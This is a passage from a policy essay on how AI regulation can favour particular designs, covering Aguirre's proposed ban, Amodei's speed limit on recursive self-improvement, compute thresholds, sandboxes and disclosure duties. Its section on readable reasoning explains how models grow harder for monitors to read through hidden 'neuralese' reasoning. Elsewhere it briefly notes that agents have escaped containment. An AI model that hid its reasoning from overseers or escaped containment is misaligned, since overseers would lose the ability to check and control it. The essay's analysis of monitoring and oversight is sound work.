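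In an extension of the model, Gans allows research to reveal harm before anyone adopts the technology. This gives regulators a reason to delay adoption and fund research into the dangers. When catastrophe is possible, research into whether a path is safe is the most valuable thing to keep open, and that may require closing the path to ordinary users for a while.

### What variety costs

Each additional approach needs its own safety work. Suppose a group of researchers working on one design would find 90% of its dangerous flaws, leaving 10%. If the group splits evenly between two unrelated designs and everyone works at the same rate as before, √0.1, or about 32%, of the flaws remain in each. Methods that carry over between designs reduce this loss. A test for a transformer will mostly work on a hybrid, but it may be useless for a planner that operates on lists of numbers. Splitting the work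 therefore leaves the most additional flaws when the designs have least in common, which is also when variety gives the most protection.

Keeping several paths open can also take time that society may not have. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Mowshowitz writes that, by simple extrapolation, AI might take over the whole process in less than a year. If so, an alternative that needs five years of development would arrive too late to be a real option, unless something slowed the leader.

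Slowing everyone down also has drawbacks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first and partly because people would lose its benefits. His company would lose revenue from a pause, but that has no bearing on whether authoritarian states might build AI first.

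Some alternatives to language models could be harder to oversee, as Byrnes worries brain-like learners could be. A policy of keeping every path open would protect these designs as well as the promising ones.

### Aguirre's ban on autonomous general intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to close one path deliberately. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He would prevent companies from building systems that are strong in all three, but would leave on the market tools such as self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, and AlphaFold, which is highly capable at one task and has no autonomy.

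This ban would still allow much of the variety that safety researchers want. A Predictor like Bengio's would be general and intelligent but have no goals of its own, and Drexler's services would each do a limited job. The ban would prohibit the most powerful agents, whatever network they ran on, and the brain-like learners that worry Byrnes. Because it describes what a system can do, a new method would not automatically violate it.

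This is difficult to turn into a rule that officials can apply. In *Chapter 8* of his essay, Aguirre (2025) separates AI that governments must prohibit from AI that they must manage. He writes that officials must be able to check and enforce prohibitions, which need definitions that are "as crisp as possible". Autonomy doesn't have a crisp boundary, because a few lines of software can turn a model that answers questions into an agent that acts on the answers.

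Aguirre relies heavily on computation because officials can count it, and proposes capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP. AI chips could report their location, connect only to approved chips, and stop working unless a regulator renewed their licence. But a cap on computation doesn't measure autonomy, so it would block a very large Predictor with no goals while allowing a smaller agent with many.

Enforcing a ban through chips also assumes that powerful AI will keep needing enormous amounts of computation. Aguirre writes that massive neural-network training is currently the only known way to build it. If somebody found a method that needed much less computation, the cap would not restrict it.

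Better algorithms cause the same problem more gradually. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that finding hidden computers is the first task to become unmanageable as violations require less computation. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, a 10-megawatt site would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but only 29 days to reach 10²⁵.

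A government that wanted the ban to last might then try to restrict research into more efficient training. That would go much further than the original proposal, because developers of small, safe systems need efficient methods too.

### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

Amodei's proposal would close a path for a limited time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. After training a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. A qualified government agency could make the wait much longer.

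Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, which Amodei calls an experiment that may grow longer. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the voluntary wait is much shorter than the one he recommends for everyone. That gap is a good argument for a law, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and one that waited alone for 90 days could lose its lead.

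Two estimates suggest that the limit would have a modest effect. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project gives one in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026) give the other in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where ASI means artificial superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
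|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't independently support each other. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is large.

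The speed limit treats designs fairly evenly because it restricts a use of AI regardless of architecture. It might even help alternatives a little, since a small laboratory with an unfamiliar method would not be building a frontier model and could presumably use the newest AI for its research while the leaders waited. But a few extra months would not be enough for a laboratory like LawZero to catch up, because it plans to demonstrate its first products only in 2027.

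Several critics want a much longer delay. Lifland supports the waiting period but would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and argues that the only safe response is to stop the car.

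In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest, as one option, letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. In the long run, they prefer a limit on risk itself, assessed by independent experts. Unlike a waiting period, this would give companies a reason to choose safer designs, even ones that were ten times less efficient. But nobody can measure the risk objectively. Their example limit, an existential risk below 1% a month, would also allow about 11% over a year, which many people would find far too high.

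### Keeping the reasoning readable

Requiring AI reasoning to be readable is the restriction most likely to affect architecture. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a language model can do only so much computation before it produces the next token, so it works through hard problems by writing down intermediate steps. A developer can instead let the network do more of its reasoning internally, for example by passing its numbers through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Critics call this hidden reasoning "neuralese".

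*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) called readable reasoning a promising but fragile safety tool and asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper (Constantin, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

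Demands for readable reasoning are becoming stronger, though none amounts to a legal ban. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that people must remain able to scrutinise AI as it becomes more capable. If regulators or large customers adopted that view, developers would have a reason to avoid building models that reason without words.

Barring those designs might not preserve readable reasoning, because ordinary progress also weakens it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes make models better at reasoning without writing it out, and so does lower perplexity, which every developer wants. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. The study used indirect measures, but it concludes that models will become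 harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A rule against systems that don't reason in words could therefore keep out rivals while the dominant approach gradually lost the advantage of readable reasoning too. It could also exclude systems that people can check in other ways. An additive model writes no reasoning, but a doctor can see exactly how it works. A planner with a mathematical proof may give an inspector something better than a written explanation.

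Developers may be able to restore readability through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model for reasoning that carries information about its final output. Suppose an answer is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, which is one bit of uncertainty. If reading the reasoning lets someone predict which it is with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits. The method improved monitoring in all three models tested, each of which had become harder to monitor. This is encouraging, though reasoning that predicts the output could still leave out a hidden motive.

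If the result holds for frontier models, regulators could require that overseers be able to detect bad behaviour and let developers decide how. A system that doesn't reason in words would be acceptable if its developer found another way to show what it was doing. For now, no agreed test applies equally to written reasoning, curves and proofs, so a temporary preference for readable text is defensible for powerful general agents, though there is little reason to extend it to narrow tools.

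### Justifying a closure and undoing it

Governments can often wait for evidence and then act, so severe harm alone does not justify closing a path. The case is strongest when the harm would also be irreversible, would arrive with too little warning, and looks unlikely to be repaired in time. A government that closes a path on these grounds accepts a known loss, including the benefits of systems that would have turned out to be safe, to avoid a worse one.

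Closing an obscure path is harder to reverse than closing the dominant one. If a government banned large language-model agents for five years and then changed its mind, companies would return quickly, because the technology has huge numbers of users and engineers and many uses that would stay legal. A five-year ban on a method with thirty specialists could end it permanently. Officials are likely to give most thought to closing the dominant path, because that would disrupt more people, although the decision to close an obscure one may need more care.

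Reversing a ban also requires evidence, which the ban itself can prevent anyone from collecting. European breeders of gene-edited crops faced this problem. A ban on powerful autonomous AI could avoid it by allowing licensed experiments in secure laboratories, with the results going to people who have no financial stake in them. This would not be completely safe, since agents have escaped containment before. The government should also say in advance what evidence would persuade it to lift the ban, because companies will otherwise argue that any year without an incident proves the ban unnecessary.

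Amodei's speed limit is the easiest of the three closures to undo. If a 90-day wait proved unnecessary, a government could drop it and would have lost only the time spent waiting. But the clause, as Lifland quotes it, lets the agency lengthen the wait and does not mention shortening it. A fixed review date would correct this.

Aguirre's ban would be harder to reverse, even though companies would be eager to resume the banned work. It would need international agreements, licensed chips and a body with the power to switch those chips off. Governments might find other uses for these controls, such as restricting what their opponents can run, and keep them after the original reason had gone.

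## How can rules avoid choosing a design by accident?

Officials often choose a design by accident because they base rules on a proxy, something that merely accompanied the danger at the time. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls it "governance misspecification" when the proxy fails. Several drafting techniques reduce the risk. Most have a long record in aviation, building or finance, where some have also failed badly.

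### Requiring a result

A performance standard requires a result and lets developers choose the design, while a design standard prescribes the means. One of the EU's newest AI rules comes close to a performance standard. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, bans systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers a system built for other purposes if it foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. It has applied since 2 December 2026, whatever kind of network produces the image.

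An authority can enforce this ban by trying to make the images and checking the results. Most of the dangers of general-purpose AI are much harder to test for. Wang and colleagues explain that a good test has a clear target, covers a known range of inputs and gives the same result when others repeat it, and that general models undermine all three. Testing also takes staff, and the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 when its enforcement powers began in August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

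Rules that specify a result can fail if nobody checks the result in time, as happened in New Zealand. In the early 1990s, the country replaced detailed building rules with a code that required results, such as walls that keep out damaging water. Builders adopted new claddings and untreated timber, inspectors approved them, and the walls rotted over the following years. In 2009, the accounting firm PwC estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion. Weak inspection and poor workmanship were also partly to blame, but the code had relied on officials to judge in advance whether an unfamiliar wall would leak.

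Open-ended wording also favours companies with large legal teams, which can argue about what "reasonable and adequate" means. Australia's building code deals with this by letting builders either follow a published specification that counts as compliant or show that another design meets the same requirement. The specification helps small firms most, but an AI regulator would probably write its first one for a language model, so the second option has to work in practice for developers of other kinds of AI.

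### Proving safety by other means

Under American aviation law, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can certify an aircraft that breaks a specific design rule if other features provide "an equivalent level of safety". If a feature is so new that no rule fits it, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

The FAA did this in 2007 for the lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. Boeing had calculated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries failed before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours, and regulators grounded it. Investigators found that Boeing had not allowed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell. The 787 flew again that spring with better-protected batteries. The special conditions had let a new technology into service, but the FAA had accepted a badly wrong calculation. A proof about an AI system could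 fail in the same way if its world model left something out.

An equivalence test can also end up requiring new products to resemble existing ones. Most new medical devices in the United States reach the market because the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Until 1997, a device with no equivalent on the market automatically went into the strictest class, however low its risk. Congress then created a separate route for new low-risk devices.

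The Digital Omnibus added an equivalence clause to the AI Act. If another EU product law gives "an equivalent or higher level of protection", the European Commission can limit the overlapping AI Act duties for the products concerned. It must specify the cases by 2 August 2027. The clause will spare some manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, but because it covers equivalence between laws rather than designs, it will not help a developer who wants to submit a mathematical proof in place of a test. That developer would need a right to propose other evidence, a deadline for the regulator's answer and published reasons that later applicants could rely on.

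### Thresholds that officials can revise

Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. It adopts a delegated act, and the European Parliament and the member states then have three months to block it, or six if they ask for more time. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission must use this power "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware.

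The Commission has not yet updated the threshold, and the consolidated text from late July still has the original figure. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, experts and EU governments were urging an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

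Part of the difficulty with a compute threshold is deciding whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, while cheaper computation is a reason to raise it, because more small developers cross the line. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Some frontier models already need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a single threshold cannot cover these efficient models and still exempt everyone else's.

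Changing a threshold's number also doesn't help if the measure no longer tracks ability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that scaled pretraining made regulators' work easier, because they could follow chips and energy and roughly predict what a training run would produce. If progress comes from other methods, regulators need the power to replace the measure as well as the number. Even small updates may be risky for American agencies. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses the courts' "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance.

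### Combining capability, reach and compute

An annex to the AI Act lists the criteria the Commission uses to designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. They include benchmark results, the number of users and the kinds of input and output a model handles. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a large effect on the market.

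How a law combines such criteria matters as much as which ones it picks. The systems in this table are invented.

| System | High compute | High capability | Wide reach | Compute alone | All three | Any two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Small agent distilled from a larger model | No | Yes | Yes | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Readable research model with modest abilities | Yes | No | No | Covered | Missed | Missed |
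| New planner that is good at hacking, with few users | No | Yes | No | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A rule that requires any two criteria correctly classifies the small agent and the readable model, which a rule based on compute alone gets wrong. It still misses the planner, so a law would also need to cover any system with a sufficiently dangerous capability, even if it meets no other criterion.

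Heim and Koessler would keep compute as the first filter because capability and reach are hard to know early. A capability trigger also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one brings new duties. A regulator can reduce that temptation by running some of the tests itself. In the EU, the criteria for systemic risk will probably stay as they are for now, because the Commission gave them low priority for 2026 in an internal note.

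### Duties on companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposes regulating the largest developers as companies. Its sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year or plans to in the current one. A covered company might have to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or running. Officials would not have to decide what counts as a new model, and they could address dangers that lie outside any model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a foreign government stealing an algorithm.

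This would help most developers of alternatives. LawZero's public funding is far below the threshold, so it could train a very large Predictor without triggering the duties. A frontier company could not avoid the duties by changing architecture.

However, the sample clause has a small flaw because it accidentally ties its coverage to particular methods. It defines the covered research as work on advanced models, "particularly deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures", trained on extensive datasets. A company that spent $2 billion on a general planner with hand-written rules could argue that it was exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the wording only as an illustration. Deleting the reference to methods would fix the flaw, since the clause also describes the aim of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks.

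They expect some companies to split their spending among subsidiaries, but think courts could deal with this, as they do in banking and labour law. They have no good answer if dangerous abilities spread to small developers. The reported cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run suggests that a capable model can cost far less than a billion dollars, although that figure excludes salaries and earlier experiments.

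Banking has tested this kind of trigger, using size as an easily measured but imperfect proxy for risk. After the financial crisis, the United States applied stricter rules to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and in 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which they applied automatically to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and collapsed the following March. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also weaker rules and supervision.

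US officials are considering another company-level approach, a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Lawfare describes the main criticisms as industry capture and stifling rules, and argues that careful design can limit both. If today's leading companies supplied most of the body's expertise, its tests would also tend to fit language models.

### Review dates, expiry clauses and the cost of change

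A review clause makes officials look at a rule again, and an expiry clause ends it unless they act. The AI Act has a review clause that requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. Such reviews can easily turn into a search for things to add, so a useful one would also examine which designs developers had abandoned and whether the rule had contributed.

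An expiry date puts the burden on those who want to keep a rule to get it renewed, though they often succeed. In 1998 Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years, then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. Rules do sometimes lapse, as a surveillance power in the 2001 Patriot Act did in March 2020 after Congress failed to agree on an extension. Companies that had built their products around an AI rule would be well placed to lobby for its renewal.

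Frequent change has a cost. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that the AI Act's perpetual experimentation makes it a less stable environment. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on equipment for proving that its system is safe. The equipment saves $4 million a year for five years, unless the regulator changes the test and makes it useless. If there is a 40% chance of such a change at the end of each year, the expected saving in millions of dollars is

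4 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + 0.6⁴) ≈ 9.2

The investment does not pay. If the regulator instead reviews the test only after three years, with the same overall 78% chance that it will have changed by the fourth, the expected saving rises to 12 + 0.216 × 8, or about $13.7 million. Fixed review dates therefore protect investment better than letting the regulator change the test at any time, though a bad test may last longer. An exception for emergencies would limit that harm.

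Lawmakers can protect investment by exempting existing products, but this favours designs already in use. Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the new duties begin can generally stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. A company that replaced an opaque model with a readable one could lose the exemption. Lawmakers could set an end date for the exemption, or preserve it when a change makes a system safer.

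### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under supervision before it has to meet every rule in full. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first well-known one in 2016, for financial products. It accepted 50 of the 146 applications in the first two rounds, and 41 of those companies ran a test.

In 2020 Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements compared companies that had entered the sandbox with those that had not. Those that entered raised about 15% more capital over the next two years, and their chance of raising any rose by about half. This is fairly good evidence that a sandbox reassures investors, which a developer with an unfamiliar design needs to do. But the authority chose companies it considered promising, so some might have attracted money anyway. The study also didn't measure whether the products were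 safer or more varied.

The AI Act's sandboxes are too new for a comparable study. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had one running and 16 countries had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and in December 2025 the Spanish authority published guidance for other companies based on the experience. The Digital Omnibus gave every country an extra year, until August 2027, to get a sandbox running.

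A company in an AI regulatory sandbox avoids fines under the AI Act if it follows its agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but it remains liable for any harm. On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed on common principles for all regulatory sandboxes, which can include temporary exemptions from legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles are not binding, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's proposal for them as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

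A temporary exemption only delays the problem if the company leaves the sandbox and then faces a test that its design cannot take. The sandbox has to produce a new test, or at least a written decision about what evidence will count. Access to sandboxes also matters. The EU's AI Office may open its own, but mainly for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for those inside very large online platforms. A start-up with a narrow, verified tool would have to apply to a national authority, and Marcelin warns that these authorities may differ widely in resources and strictness.

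### An illustration: redrafting a duty about system prompts

The duties in the EU's Code of Practice to supply a system prompt and a list of refused topics presuppose a pretrained language model. Their purpose is to tell officials what the system should not do and what holds it back. An invented redraft could ask for that directly:

> The developer must describe the limits on what the system will do precisely enough for an evaluator to tell whether a given action breaks them. The developer must also supply every standing instruction, filter or setting that enforces those limits and could be changed without retraining or rebuilding the system. If the system takes instructions as text, the developer can comply by supplying a list of refused topics, the full system prompt and the settings of any separate filters.

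The last sentence is there for small companies, which could comply with an ordinary chatbot without paying a lawyer to interpret the rest.

| System | Limits | Controls that someone could change |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | List of refused topics | System prompt and filter settings |
| Planner with a verified safety layer | Formal specification of permitted actions | The safety program and its settings |
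| LawZero's Predictor with a Guardrail | Definition of the harm to avoid | The level of added risk at which it blocks an answer |

The regulator would get useful information about all three systems, whereas the original wording would yield nothing about the planner. The regulator would also learn more about chatbots, because a duty to supply the prompt does not cover a filter that runs outside the model.

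Enforcement would be harder, because an incomplete description is less obvious than a missing system prompt. An evaluator could rerun 300 randomly chosen recorded cases using only the disclosed controls and check whether the system still blocked the same requests. If a hidden control affected 1% of cases, this test would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching it at least once. If it affected 0.1% of cases, the chance would be only 26%. Language models also vary their answers from run to run, so some mismatches could occur even if the description were complete.

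Companies could argue about what counts as rebuilding, for instance when they add a small set of trained parameters to an existing model. Comparing developers would also take more work, since a list of topics and a formal specification have little in common. The EU's evaluation unit would need someone who could read the specification, or the money to hire an outside expert.
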